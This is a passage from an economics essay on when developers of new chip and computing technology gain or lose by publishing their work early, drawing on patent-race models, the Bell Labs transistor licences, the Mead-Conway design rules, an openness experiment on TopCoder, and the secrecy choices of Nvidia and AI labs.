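A hypothetical example shows the trade-off between convincing investors and helping rivals. Suppose a firm has a 50% chance of winning a $100 million prize, so it is worth $50 million. Investors who can't tell it from weaker firms value it at $20 million, including the $10 million it wants to raise. It would have to sell half the company, leaving the founders with a stake worth $25 million. Now suppose it publishes enough to convince investors, but this helps rivals and cuts its chance of winning to 40%. The company is then worth $40 million, the founders sell only a quarter, and their stake is worth $30 million, so they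 should publish. If publishing cut the chance to 30%, their stake would be worth only $20 million, and they should not. The break-even point is 35%.

The argument also fails if the firm can convince investors in private. A venture capital fund can send an expert to read the circuit designs under a confidentiality agreement without rivals learning anything. Publishing is more useful when a firm wants money from many sources, or when funders would rather hear what independent researchers think. Publishing helps little if those researchers can't check the claim that matters most, such as how much energy an unbuilt chip will use.

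### Publishing to keep others from patenting

An inventor can get a patent only on something new. A published description becomes prior art, the public knowledge against which examiners compare later applications. A firm can therefore publish an idea to stop others from patenting it, a tactic known as defensive publication. Publishing is far cheaper than patenting, which von Hippel notes typically costs thousands of dollars and can take years. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2018) lists defensive publication among the motives economists have proposed for disclosure in patent races.

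A publication blocks rivals' patents only on what it describes and what would be obvious from it. A paper on the theory of noisy circuits may not stop a rival from patenting the particular circuit that makes the theory practical, and the developer that published it might then need the rival's permission to build its own machine. Publishing can also destroy the developer's own right to a patent. American law gives inventors a year after publication to apply, but European law generally gives them no such period, so a careful firm files before it publishes.

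Disclosure can attract lawsuits as well as prevent them. One respondent to the embedded Linux survey wrote that revealed code helps against patent suits by establishing prior art. Another feared that revealing code would prompt large competitors to sue. Both could be right, since a small firm that publishes its code also makes it easier for others to check that code against their existing patents.

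### When a smaller share is worth more

Releasing theory and tools raises a firm's revenue only if the market grows by a larger factor than the firm's share shrinks. Suppose a closed firm holds 80% of a $100 million market and earns $80 million. If it opens its theory and tools, and new competitors reduce its share to 40%, the market has to more than double for the firm to earn more than before. The market would have to grow by just over a third if the firm kept a 60% share, and more than quadruple if it kept only 20%.

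Release needs less market growth to pay off if the secret won't last. Suppose the closed firm keeps its 80% share for one year, then the method leaks and its share falls to 40%. Over five years it earns $80 million plus four times $40 million, or $240 million. An open firm with a 40% share throughout would match that in a market of $120 million a year, so release would pay off if the market grew by more than 20%, rather than 100%. Competition may push prices down, and published tools need documentation and support, both of which would raise this threshold.

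The $100 million is a guess when nobody can yet program the machine. If the firm stays closed and finds no good use for its chip, the market may be close to zero, and doubling it would be easy but worth little. Release is most likely to create a large market when missing software is the main obstacle. Outsiders also need a simulator good enough to test ideas on, and what they find must beat a GPU by enough to justify buying unfamiliar hardware. The developer then has to deliver machines before a competitor does. Openness may also win over some buyers who would hesitate to depend on a computer that only one company understands.

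Outside invention adds much less if customers already know what they want to run. A free library also won't make up for a chip that is too expensive or unreliable.

### Advertising and lock-in

A developer can also release work as marketing, without seriously expecting outsiders to contribute. AI companies have long faced this accusation. Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) review the research on "open-washing", the misleading use of the word "open" in marketing, in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*, their report on a workshop about responsible openness. They also warn that selective openness can strengthen a firm's standards and the community around them without giving anyone else real control. Their example is PyTorch, a widely used free library for building AI models. The owner of such a platform can influence which designs, working methods and tests become the default.

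A free library for a new chip could work the same way. Users own the programs they write, but if those programs run well on only one company's machine, switching means rewriting them. Whether users are locked in depends less on the licence than on whether competitors are allowed to build chips that run the same programs and whether the published interface is complete enough for them to try.

Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, agrees that openness serves the leading AI firms, but thinks others may still benefit. He compares openness to outsourcing, in which a firm leaves part of the work to companies further down the chain, and calls the motive "strategic market openness". Even partly open resources can cut other firms' costs, help them build skills, and perhaps let them catch up. A self-interested release may therefore be quite useful to the public, though even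 a sincere one may be useless if it leaves out the layer people need.

*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to test a developer's motives over time. In its model, a developer chooses how open to make a general-purpose AI system, on a scale from 0 to 1, and a second company adapts the system for a particular use. The second company's cost of improving the system is divided by the level of openness, so improving a half-open system costs twice as much as improving a fully open one. Openness attracts this work, but it reduces the developer's direct income and makes it rely more on reputation. Without regulation, developers of weak systems often choose partial openness because they need the help. As the starting system gets better, they prefer to close it and charge for access.

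Qiu and colleagues say that this matches how AI companies behave, and cite Google's practice of releasing less capable open models beside stronger closed ones. It also resembles what Henkel and colleagues found among component makers behind the leading edge. Unlike AI models, chips let a company publish all its software and still charge for every machine, so a hardware developer has less reason to stop publishing as its product improves. If it still stops publishing its tools and interface once the chip sells, its early openness was probably a substitute for a finished product.

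## Does early disclosure bring in more researchers and better results?

Two episodes in chip history suggest that outsiders will contribute to a new technology if they get enough to work with. Economists have also measured what happened in several fields when inventions became easier or harder for others to use. Most of these inventions already worked, whereas a start-up that releases a simulator is sharing something unfinished. One experiment, a programming contest for 733 people, directly tested the sharing of unfinished work.

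### Bell Labs teaches the transistor

Three physicists at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly AT&T, built the first working transistor in 1947. Mervin Kelly, one of the laboratory's senior executives, declared the invention "Bell Labs confidential" and gave the work a code name, as Hoddeson (2002) recounts in *True Genius*. Bell filed for patents in June 1948 and announced the transistor on 1 July. Competitors then knew that a transistor could be built, and from 1950 they could read the main patents, but they had no permission to make transistors and little idea how.

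Bell supplied the rest in stages. In September 1951 it invited nearly 300 guests to a five-day symposium. The programme in Bell Telephone Record's *1951 Transistor Symposium* (1951) covers the physics, the behaviour of experimental transistors, and circuits such as amplifiers, counters and parts of a computer, but has no session on manufacturing. According to PBS, guests left knowing what a transistor could do but with "little idea of how to build one".

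The armed forces wanted several companies to supply them with transistors, which meant teaching those companies, but they also wanted to keep the technology from foreign rivals. They helped choose the guests for the 1951 symposium, and more than 100 of those guests came from the services and government agencies. The material was "restricted", and only American citizens or people with military clearance could attend. Bell also withheld a powerful new method of purifying germanium, the material used in early transistors, for almost two years.

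Bell taught transistor manufacturing to other companies in April 1952. To attend, a company had to buy a patent licence for $25,000 (about $245,000 in 2021 dollars), which counted as an advance against future royalties. Computer History Museum's *1952* describes a nine-day course for more than 100 representatives of 40 companies, with a tour of Bell's transistor factory in Allentown, Pennsylvania. (EEJournal's *The Transistor at 75* notes that one history of the industry lists only 34 companies.) Bell then published the lessons in volumes that engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's Cookbook".

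Those who took up the offer included Jack Kilby and Sony. Kilby attended the course for a small component maker and later co-invented the integrated circuit. Sony was a struggling young company when it applied for a licence in 1953, and a few years later its pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units.

Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger (2021), in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, measured the wider effect by counting how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's. They matched 72 patents from Bell's transistor group with a control group of other firms' patents from the same year and technical class, with the same number of citations before 1952. The two groups had similar citation rates until the 1952 symposium. Afterwards, citations to Bell's patents rose by about 135% relative to the control group's average.

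Teaching seems to have helped a good deal. Firms that sent staff to a symposium increased their citations by about six times the control average, although they were also the firms most interested in transistors to begin with. But few firms attended, and those that attended neither symposium produced about two thirds of the total increase. Many of those firms presumably learned from Bell's patents and books.

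In the study's table, young and small companies accounted for about 30% of the increase in citations, compared with 44% of citations in the control group. Their citations grew by 94%, which is a large rise but less than the average. These figures don't show that licensing favoured newcomers over established firms, and they seem to contradict Nagler and colleagues' claim that young and small companies contributed disproportionately to the increase.

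Nagler and colleagues acknowledge three limitations of their study. No other patent of the period was closely comparable to the transistor, though they got similar results by comparing different groups of firms citing the same Bell patents. They can't tell whether licensing produced new inventions or only brought forward ones that would have come anyway. Bell also sold licences and lessons together, so their effects are hard to separate. The study is also limited as evidence on early release, because the transistor had been public for almost four years by April 1952, and the study therefore measures what permission and instruction added to an invention people already knew about.

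### Chip design without knowing the factory

In the 1970s most chip designers worked for companies that owned factories, and had to know a particular factory's process in detail. Carver Mead of Caltech and Lynn Conway of Xerox's Palo Alto research centre set out to let people design chips without that knowledge. They reduced the many pages of rules for a process to a short list that a student could learn in a few days. They taught it in a textbook, *Introduction to VLSI Systems* (1980), which universities used in draft before it was published.

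Their main technique was to express every distance as a multiple of one length, λ (lambda), which stood for the precision of the factory's process. A metal wire, for example, had to be at least 3λ wide and 3λ from the next one. If λ was 2.5 micrometres, the wire had to be at least 7.5 micrometres wide. When a finer process reduced λ to 1.5 micrometres, the same drawing could be scaled down to make the wire 4.5 micrometres wide. The designer didn't need to know how the factory etched its metal or what chemicals it used. The distances had to be large enough to suit several factories, so chips designed this way took up more silicon than an expert's design would have.

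Students who learned the method still needed someone to make their chips. In 1978 Conway taught it at MIT and arranged for the class's designs to share one production run, which divided the cost among them. In the autumn of 1979 her group at Xerox did the same for about a dozen universities. Students sent in their designs as text files over the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, and Hewlett-Packard made the chips. The run included 82 designs by 124 people, who received their packaged chips about a month after the deadline. One design was an early version of the graphics processor around which James Clark later founded Silicon Graphics. From 1981 a government-funded service called MOSIS offered shared runs regularly, and Tiny Tapeout still combines designs in this way.

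This partial release was well judged. Mead and Conway published the design method and the rules that connected it to manufacturing, while the factories kept their manufacturing processes secret. Someone with no connection to a chip company could attend a lecture and have a working chip within a few months.

The 124 designers are good evidence that simple rules and shared manufacturing helped new people start designing chips. They are weaker evidence of better results, since nobody ran comparable courses without the rules or without the factory. It is also unclear how much the published method would have achieved without access to manufacturing. A student who could only simulate her chip would have learned less from her mistakes and had no physical chip to show an investor.

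### Inventions opened and closed by order

Firms usually choose what to reveal, so a study of open inventions may measure the firms' judgement as well as the effect of openness. Governments sometimes make the choice instead. In 1949 the United States sued AT&T for shutting competitors out of the telephone equipment market, and a 1956 settlement, known as the consent decree, forced the company to license all its existing patents free of charge.

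*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compared those patents with closely matched patents of other companies and found a lasting increase in follow-on invention, but only outside telecommunications. An earlier version (Watzinger and colleagues, 2017) estimated the overall increase at 17% and attributed it mainly to young and small companies. Nagler and colleagues found the same pattern across fields for the transistor licences.

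The likely explanation is that Bell still controlled the telephone market. Its operating companies bought more than 90% of their equipment from Western Electric, Bell's own manufacturer. Free access to Bell's inventions therefore did little for outsiders with a better telephone switch, because they had almost nobody to sell it to, while those with a better hearing aid or radio had plenty of customers.

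The two episodes also suggest that outsiders cared less about the fee than about what the invention could do and whether they could get it at all. When Nagler and colleagues re-estimated the effect of the 1956 decree without the transistor patents, they again found a rise of about 17%, compared with 135% for the transistor in 1952. Yet the 1952 licences cost $25,000 plus royalties, while the 1956 licences were free. Citations to the transistor patents did not rise any further when the decree made those free too. A free licence is unlikely to attract many people to a technology they don't value.

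Biology laboratories study diseases with mice that have had genes added or removed, and DuPont held patents on some of the main techniques for making them. In the late 1990s the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, negotiated agreements that made some of these mice cheaper and simpler for academics to use. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2016) linked each mouse to the scientific papers about it, then compared later research on the affected mice with research on other engineered mice, before and after the agreements.

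Research with the newly accessible mice increased significantly, mainly because scientists used them to explore a wider range of questions. Murray and colleagues also found that new researchers entered the field, and that scientists did not create fewer new mice even though others could now use them easily. But academics gain reputation when others build on their mice, whereas a chip company may lose sales, so this is weak evidence about whether companies would keep investing after releasing their designs.

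During the Second World War, the US Patent and Trademark Office ordered inventors to keep more than 11,000 patent applications secret, including work on radar, cryptography and synthetic materials (Gross, 2023). Each order barred the inventor from disclosing the invention and withheld the patent. The office cancelled most of the orders together when the war ended, which allowed Gross to study the effects of secrecy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation*.

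Firms that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting into other technical fields until at least 1960. Secrecy also limited commercial use of the inventions and held back later work based on them. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2019) cites an early version of the paper, which found that secret patents filed in 1945 received 15% more citations than those filed in 1940. This is consistent with longer secrecy doing more damage, since the 1945 applications stayed hidden for a much shorter time, but inventions from the two years may have differed in other ways.

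Gross also found that the orders seem to have succeeded in keeping sensitive technology out of public view. The harms he measured reflect more than secrecy, because a firm under an order also lost its patent rights for as long as the order lasted, which by itself would be a good reason to do research elsewhere. By contrast, a start-up that keeps its circuit designs as trade secrets can still sell the chip.

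### A contest with open and closed versions

In all these cases, outsiders gained or lost access to something already finished. The developer of an unbuilt computer instead releases ideas it is still working on, and outsiders may publish unfinished algorithms in return. In *"Open" disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested how sharing unfinished work affects a group of people trying to solve the same problem.

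A two-week contest on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete to write software, used a problem from Harvard Medical School. Contestants had to write a program that worked out which gene segments each of 100,000 genetic sequences came from, as quickly and accurately as possible. They could submit as many versions as they liked, and the website scored each one automatically. The 733 people who signed up came from 69 countries, and a little under half were professionals.

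Boudreau and Lakhani ranked contestants by their past performance on the site, divided the ranking into consecutive sets of three, and randomly assigned one person from each set to each of three groups. All three groups saw everyone's scores. In the closed group, contestants could not see one another's code until the contest ended. In the open group, everyone could immediately see each submission, along with its author and score, and could copy from it. The mixed group was closed for the first week and open for the second.

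The prizes totalled $1,000 a week in each group. In the closed group, the five best contestants shared the money, and first place paid $500. In the open group, the five best shared half the money, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code the winners said they had used.

| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted at least one solution | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Solutions submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
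| Times someone opened another person's code | 0 | 654 | 1,359 |
| Different approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score (out of 100) | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| Final score that one in ten contestants beat | 47 | 61 | 94 |
| Median final score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

Openness reduced participation. About 19% of the closed group submitted something, compared with 14% of the open group. Participants in the open group also submitted fewer solutions each (3.9, compared with 6.9 in the closed group) and reported working fewer hours (10, compared with 14). The hours are probably the better guide to effort, although only 60% of contestants reported them. People in the open group may have submitted fewer versions because they could learn from other people's scores, or because they wanted to hide a good idea until the last moment.

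Of the 33 active contestants in the open group, 30 looked at others' code, and they opened an average of 34 solutions each. They looked mostly at early and high-scoring solutions, and four fifths of the viewing took place in the first week. Dozens of people who never submitted anything also looked. Some may have been curious, and others may have decided after seeing the competition that they had no chance.

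The open group still got by far the best result, with less than a third as many submissions. Its best program scored 100, compared with 71 for the closed group's. Contestants in the open group took the leading program and improved it, so their scores rose together, while scores in the closed group went up and down as each contestant tried things separately. The benefit went to those near the top, however, and the median contestant did no better than in the closed group.

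The open group also tried fewer approaches than the closed group, 19 compared with 27, and its submissions were more concentrated on a few of them. To count approaches, three experts reviewed all the code and recorded which of ten basic techniques each program used. Each different combination counted as one approach. Boudreau and Lakhani conclude that people who can see a successful approach tend to converge on it.

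The evidence that early disclosure narrows the range of approaches is weaker than the evidence on participation and reuse. The open group submitted 99 programs and the closed group 319, and a group that submits fewer programs will usually try fewer approaches, whatever the rules. The open group tried more approaches per submission. Boudreau and Lakhani accept that lower effort probably explains part of the difference. They note that each person in the open group also tried fewer approaches, an average of 1.67 compared with 1.96, but people who submit less often have fewer chances to switch.

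First place in the open group also paid half as much as in the closed group, so some people may have stayed away because of the money rather than because others could copy their work. Boudreau and Lakhani meant the rule to reflect how open systems divide rewards between early and late contributors, which is reasonable, but it means the experiment tested the combined effect of disclosure and the different prize rule.

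A larger problem is that each set of rules had only one group. Contestants in the open group influenced one another, so they are not 33 independent observations. If one unusually good programmer had posted her code early, the whole group could have benefited. The mixed group fell between the other two on most measures, which is somewhat reassuring. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against concluding that openness generally gives better results. They regard the trade-off between incentives and reuse as the finding that should apply elsewhere.

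The mixed group may be the most interesting for a developer deciding when to publish. It had nearly as many participants and nearly as much variety as the closed group, and its best score was 12 points higher. Its median score was the highest of the three groups. A period of independent work followed by full disclosure might therefore combine some advantages of both, though one trial is not enough to establish that.

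### What carries over to a new kind of computer

Access led to more varied research in the mouse study and possibly less varied work in the contest, perhaps because different things were shared. The NIH agreements gave scientists a tool that each could use to investigate her own question. The open contest let programmers see one another's answers to the same question, with a score that showed whose answer was best.

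A hardware developer can release tools, such as a simulator or a programming language, which people may use in ways the makers never considered. It can also release answers, such as a trained model or a recipe for getting good results from the chip. Extropic has published both a tool, its THRML library, and a denoising model that offers an answer to what its chips should run. If the contest is a guide, many outsiders will start from the denoising model and refine it. That would be efficient if the model is close to the best use of the hardware. If a much better use exists, the field might take longer to find it than if Extropic had released only the library.

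The loss of participation carries over less directly, because contestants in the open group had to reveal their own work to rivals, while someone who downloads a free simulator can usually keep her algorithm private. Early release by the developer need not discourage outsiders, but it might if the licence required them to publish everything they built, or if they expected the developer to copy their best ideas and sell them on its own machines. Similarly, outsiders had little reason to improve telephone equipment while Bell was almost the only buyer, and they may see little reason to write software for a chip whose maker also intends to sell the main applications.

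Contestants on TopCoder also got an exact score for every attempt. A simulator can't score energy use or speed, so outsiders might settle on algorithms that look best only in simulation. Mead and Conway's students avoided this because they got real chips back. A developer can give outsiders similar access to hardware before its product is ready, by lending them prototypes or running their programs on prototypes. This may help more than additional publications.

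All the historical evidence also has a selection problem. Historians study the transistor because it changed the world, and people write about RISC-V, the open instruction set, because companies adopted it. Hardly anyone studies simulators with no downloads or open chips whose makers closed after two years. Efabless is a partial exception because its failure is well documented, mainly because its customers had to explain to their own users why their chips would not arrive.

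Studying only successful companies can be misleading. Suppose 100 similar start-ups publish their tools early and 5 succeed, while 100 others keep their tools private and 10 succeed. Someone who studies only the five open successes will find that outsiders wrote valuable software for all of them, and may well recommend openness, even though it halved a company's chance of success. Openness could just as easily have improved the odds, but nobody can tell without a list of the failures.

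The consent decree and the wartime secrecy orders avoid part of this problem, because the government decided what to open or close. But Bell's patents came from what was probably the most inventive industrial laboratory of its time, and the secrecy orders covered inventions that officials thought important to the war. The contest is the only case here with no such selection in who worked openly, because contestants were assigned at random, though they already knew that the problem was worth solving and that ordinary computers could run a solution.

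## What does a developer lose by publishing during a race?

A developer that publishes a discovery saves its rivals the time they would have spent finding it. An imaginary race shows how much the developer can lose by doing so. Two firms each need two discoveries to build a machine, and the first to have both takes the whole prize. Each firm makes one discovery a year on average, at random times, so a firm that has searched for six months without success is no closer than when it began. The leader has one discovery and the follower has none.

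Suppose the leader keeps its discovery secret. The next discovery is equally likely to come from either firm. If the leader makes it, the leader wins. If the follower makes it, the firms are level and the leader's chance drops to 1/2. The leader therefore wins with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Together the firms make two discoveries a year, so the average wait for the next one is 6 months. Half the time, the race continues for another 6 months on average, so the average time until the machine arrives is 6 + 1/2 × 6 = 9 months.

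If the leader publishes, both firms need one more discovery, and the leader's chance of winning falls from 3/4 to 1/2. Without discounting, publishing benefits the leader only if the prize grows by more than half. Discounting at 10% a year lowers that threshold only to about 48%. Buyers get the machine after 6 months, three months sooner than without publication, but the leader bears the loss.

The leader loses less with a partial release. Suppose it publishes only enough to double the follower's speed on the follower's first discovery. The follower is then twice as likely as the leader to make the next discovery, and the leader wins with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. The prize has to grow by only an eighth to make up for the leader's lower chance of winning.

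### Revealing early successes and hiding late ones

In this race, the first discovery earns nothing by itself, and both firms know that the machine is possible. Song and Zhao drop both assumptions. In their model, the first of two stages may be impossible, and firms pay for as long as they work on it. The first firm to announce a solution collects a reward, but its rival can then start on the second stage too. Keeping the solution secret lets a firm work on the second stage alone, but it has to share the first-stage reward if its rival has also solved that stage.

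Song and Zhao find that firms disclose early successes, hide later ones, and eventually give up if they have not succeeded. After an early success, a firm expects its rival to keep trying for a long time and perhaps succeed, so it discloses and takes the reward while it can. Later, the rival is close to giving up. Announcing a success then would reveal that the problem is solvable and how to solve it, so the successful firm stays silent and waits for the rival to leave.

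In one example, the first stage, if solvable, takes a year on average, the second takes two, and the firms begin 80% sure that the first is solvable. The firms disclose successes for about five weeks, hide them for the next ten, and then quit. If research costs a quarter as much, they disclose successes for about 16 months but still hide them for ten weeks.

In the model, developers disclose their work only if the first reward is large enough. If both stages take equally long, the first reward must be larger than the second. This condition is hard to meet for a new computer, since most of the money comes from selling the machine. A start-up might still meet it if publishing the theory brings in funding it could not get otherwise.

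Large prizes can also discourage disclosure. *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races* (Kim and Poggi, 2025) models two firms that can develop a product with an old technology or look for a faster one. A firm that finds the faster technology can patent it and sell its rival a licence, or use it secretly. The rival learns from the patent how far ahead the firm is, and may respond by giving up its own search and rushing to develop the product with the old technology.

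In Kim and Poggi's model, firms conceal a new technology if the prize is very large and the law strongly protects prior users, meaning firms that were already using an invention in secret when someone else patented it. Concealment slows innovation because each firm has to find the technology for itself. With a more moderate prize or weaker protection, firms patent the technology and license it. The prizes in AI chips and quantum computing are very large, so the model gives some reason to expect secrecy there, at least for inventions that a firm can use without revealing them.

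### When publishing drives a rival out

A leader can gain by revealing its progress if the news makes the follower quit. In the imaginary race, a leader with no rival is certain to win. If publishing makes the follower quit with probability q, the leader wins with probability q + (1 − q)/2, which is more than 3/4 only if q is more than 1/2. Customers wait longer if the follower quits, because a lone leader takes a year on average to make its last discovery.

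Gill (2004), in *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results*, examines when the tactic is likely to succeed. In the model, a leader has an intermediate result, and its rival does not know whether the leader will pay to develop it into a product. Publishing shows that the leader intends to continue, but it also helps a rival with a worse result close part of the gap.

Suppose development costs 0.4 on a scale where the best possible product earns 1, and competition leaves each firm with 60% of what its product would earn alone. A follower that is sure the leader will continue then covers its costs only if its own result is at least 1/3. Suppose also that publishing closes half the gap between the two results. If a leader with a result of 0.3 publishes, every follower below 1/3 quits, because publishing cannot raise anyone above 0.3. But a leader with a result of 0.8 would raise even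 the worst follower to 0.4, so no follower would quit.

Gill finds that when competition is weak and development costs are moderate, leaders abandon poor results, publish promising ones, and keep very good ones secret unless rivals would learn little from them. If development is cheap and competition is not too strong, rivals continue regardless of what the leader publishes, so the leader publishes nothing. If development is expensive, publishing reliably deters them. A chip start-up might therefore deter another start-up that can barely afford a prototype, but it is unlikely to deter a company the size of Nvidia.

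Gill suggests Boeing's 7E7 airliner as a possible example of this tactic. Boeing announced the concept in December 2002, almost six years before the aircraft was due to enter service, and stated its commitment to it in a press release the next month. In June 2003 Boeing named the composite materials it would use for the wings and fuselage. Software companies also announced products early. Of 123 important programs announced between 1985 and 1995, 22% took at least a year to reach the market.

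Publishing can also make a patent harder to get. In *Strategic Disclosure in the Patent System*, Lichtman, Baker and Kraus (2000) argue that a leader can discourage followers by publishing, because each publication adds to the prior art and leaves less for the winner to patent. This also narrows any patent the leader wins, so the tactic makes sense only if having fewer rivals is worth that loss.

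Baker and Mezzetti's *Disclosure as a Strategy in the Patent Race* (2005) adds that publishing prolongs the race, because an invention that was good enough to patent before the publication may no longer be. A firm that fears its rival is about to file could therefore publish to gain time. Gill reports Baker and Mezzetti's calculation that one in six of the patents IBM received between 1996 and 2001 cited IBM's own earlier disclosures in its technical bulletin. IBM therefore did not limit its disclosures to work it had decided not to patent.

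Firms that are behind have less to gain from publishing to block a leader's patent. Lichtman and colleagues point out that a follower with a real chance of overtaking the leader might destroy its own future patent. In their model, publishing for this purpose never benefits the follower if that chance is above 50%. They were writing when American law favoured the first to invent, which protected leaders from a follower's publications. Since 2013 the law has favoured the first inventor to file, so a leader that delays both filing and publishing is now more exposed.

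### What a rival learns from success alone

A developer can announce that its machine works without explaining how. Rivals then learn that the goal is reachable, but also that someone else is ahead. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 40% chance that a new kind of chip can work at all, and a 50% chance that its own project would succeed if the chip can work. The project costs $30 million and success is worth $100 million. The expected return is 0.4 × 0.5 × $100 million, or $20 million, which is less than the project's cost, so the firm stays out. Once a competitor shows that the chip works, the expected return rises to $50 million and the firm should start. But if the competitor's lead has reduced the value of coming second to $50 million, the expected return is $25 million and the firm should still stay out.

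Angenendt and Ganglmair (2025), in *Competition and the Strategic Disclosure of Innovation*, model a leading firm that must decide whether to announce a pending patent application, without giving technical details, to a follower. They find that the best choice depends heavily on how similar the two firms' research is. If the projects have little in common, the follower can infer little about its own chances from the leader's success, and the risk of infringing a future patent may deter it. But if the projects are very similar, the announcement makes the follower more confident, so the leader does better to keep quiet.

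Angenendt and Ganglmair also collected press releases in which American firms announced patent applications. As the model predicts, these were more common in industries where rivals tend to retreat when a firm expands, and where firms' research had less in common. But they estimated the similarity of firms' research from the similarity of their products, which is a rough guide because two chips sold for the same purpose may work in completely different ways.

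Announcements usually reveal more than feasibility. When Extropic published its results with ordinary transistors, for example, rivals also learned which parts to use. The teams most likely to benefit are the rivals whose research is closest to Extropic's, those that already design analogue transistor circuits.

### A year in America, almost nothing in Europe

Suppose a start-up publishes a new circuit on 1 March 2026, before applying for a patent. Under the American statute, reproduced in USPTO's *First-Inventor-to-File Statutory Framework*, the inventor's own publication does not count as prior art if the application follows within a year, so the start-up can apply in the United States until 1 March 2027. In Europe, it normally can't patent the circuit once it has published it.

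American law also gives inventors who publish first some protection against rivals during that year. A rival's later disclosure of the same invention doesn't defeat the inventor's application, as the law firm Finnegan explains. Early publication can thus strengthen a developer's position in the United States while destroying it in another market.

The European exceptions are very narrow. *Non-prejudicial disclosures under Article 55 EPC*, the European Patent Office's guide to its own decisions, lists only two, each lasting six months. One covers inventions shown at an officially recognised international exhibition. The other covers an "evident abuse" against the applicant, such as a breach of confidence. When a government agency mistakenly published an application too early, the office's appeal board ruled that this was not necessarily an abuse. Neither exception covers an engineer who explains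 a circuit at an ordinary conference.

According to Wiggin's *European Patent Office publishes study and results of survey on grace period*, 7% of American applicants surveyed had had a European application fail because of an earlier disclosure. The European Patent Office estimated that applicants might use a grace period in 6% of applications if Europe introduced one. In February 2026, negotiators meeting in Munich were still discussing the details of a common grace period (European Commission, *Global Stakeholders Discuss Substantive Patent Law Harmonisation at EPO Meeting*, 2026).

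A developer can avoid most of the problem by filing one patent application and publishing the next day. It then normally has 12 months to file in other countries and keep the original filing date. But the patent office usually publishes the application 18 months after the first filing, so a developer that wants to protect a circuit as a trade secret has to leave it out of both the paper and the application.

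### CUDA, free but closed

Nvidia's CUDA is the strongest case for keeping a software layer proprietary. Introduced in 2006, it is a set of programming tools and libraries for running general calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Anyone can download it for free and read the manuals, but Nvidia keeps much of the source code private and designs the tools for its own chips. Programmers have spent almost two decades writing software with CUDA, while Nvidia has tuned the libraries for each new generation of hardware.

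A competitor with a chip as fast as Nvidia's has to persuade customers to adapt programs written for Nvidia's CUDA libraries and to retrain their staff. If Nvidia had released those libraries under an open licence, a competitor such as AMD could have modified them for its own chips and saved years of work. Nvidia does release software that helps competitors less. In 2022 it published the source code of the part of its Linux driver that runs in the operating system's core, but kept the main CUDA libraries closed.

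CUDA still has a strong position in 2026, particularly where programmers write directly for the chip, but it has serious open challengers. AMD's ROCm is largely open source and includes an interface so similar to CUDA's that software can translate much CUDA code automatically. Triton, an open-source language that began as doctoral research at Harvard and was developed further by OpenAI, lets programmers write fast routines that run on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Many AI researchers work in PyTorch and rarely touch CUDA themselves. Google, Amazon and China's Huawei have developed AI chips with their own software. CUDA is probably less of a barrier to switching chips for the largest AI companies, which can afford to rewrite their programs, than for a university laboratory or a small firm.

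CUDA weakens one argument for open source, because Nvidia attracted outside programmers without letting them change or redistribute its tools. Free access and good documentation were enough, but Nvidia already sold many graphics chips to gamers, so a student could try CUDA on her own computer. A start-up whose chip does not exist yet has no such users, and may need to offer more freedom to attract programmers.

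### Two reasons for the same silence

Developers may withhold technical details to protect their profits, to prevent harm, or both. For example, OpenAI's 2020 paper on its language model GPT-3 gave the model's size and the type of Nvidia chip used to train it. The company's technical report on GPT-4, published in March 2023, left out the size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the data and the training method. OpenAI cited both "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models.

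Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was at the time the more important reason for leaving out details, though he expected safety to become more important. Outsiders could not have learned this from the report, since either motive alone would have justified the same omissions. The two motives are hard to separate even in principle, because a detail that helps a competitor catch up may also speed up the race and leave everyone less time for safety work.

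A firm that keeps its training methods secret only because of competitors could still show them, under a confidentiality agreement, to people who can't compete with it, such as a regulator or an independent safety researcher. The GPT-4 report said that OpenAI planned to give further details to outside parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. If a firm also refuses confidential access, its secrecy needs a further explanation, such as a fear of leaks.

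The leading American laboratories now publish long "system cards" with their models. These describe safety tests, dangerous capabilities and safeguards, but usually not the model's size or training computation. Developers who release their models' weights tend to disclose more. In December 2024, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the size of its V3 model, the number and type of chips used to train it, and the training time. OpenAI did much the same in 2025 for gpt-oss, a pair of open models less capable than its best closed ones. Laboratories can evidently publish such details, and OpenAI did so when less was at stake commercially.

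### What secrecy costs the leader

Secrecy can also slow the leader down, because a firm that shows its work to nobody outside may build on a mistake for years. In 2018 a team at Delft University of Technology, working with Microsoft, reported strong evidence in *Nature* for an exotic kind of particle from which Microsoft hoped to build quantum computers. Two physicists, Sergey Frolov and Vincent Mourik, obtained more of the original data and found measurements that undermined the claim but did not appear in the paper. The team retracted it in 2021. Outsiders needed the data as well as the paper to find the error, and they could not have checked the result at all if it had remained a company secret.

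Researchers also like to publish, and an employer that forbids it may have to pay them more. The economist Scott Stern compared job offers made to the same young biologists and found that employers who let their scientists publish tended to offer lower salaries. Apple began letting its AI researchers publish in 2016, after commentators had blamed its secrecy for difficulties in hiring.

The imaginary race shows roughly how large these benefits would have to be. Suppose the prize stays the same, but corrections from outsiders and better recruits make the leader faster, while the follower gains only what the leader publishes. If the leader publishes its whole first discovery, it has to work three times as fast to restore its 3/4 chance of winning. If it publishes only enough to double the follower's speed on that discovery, it has to work about 37% faster. A few excellent recruits might make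 a small company 37% faster, but they could hardly triple its speed.

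## How do states treat open hardware when they compete?

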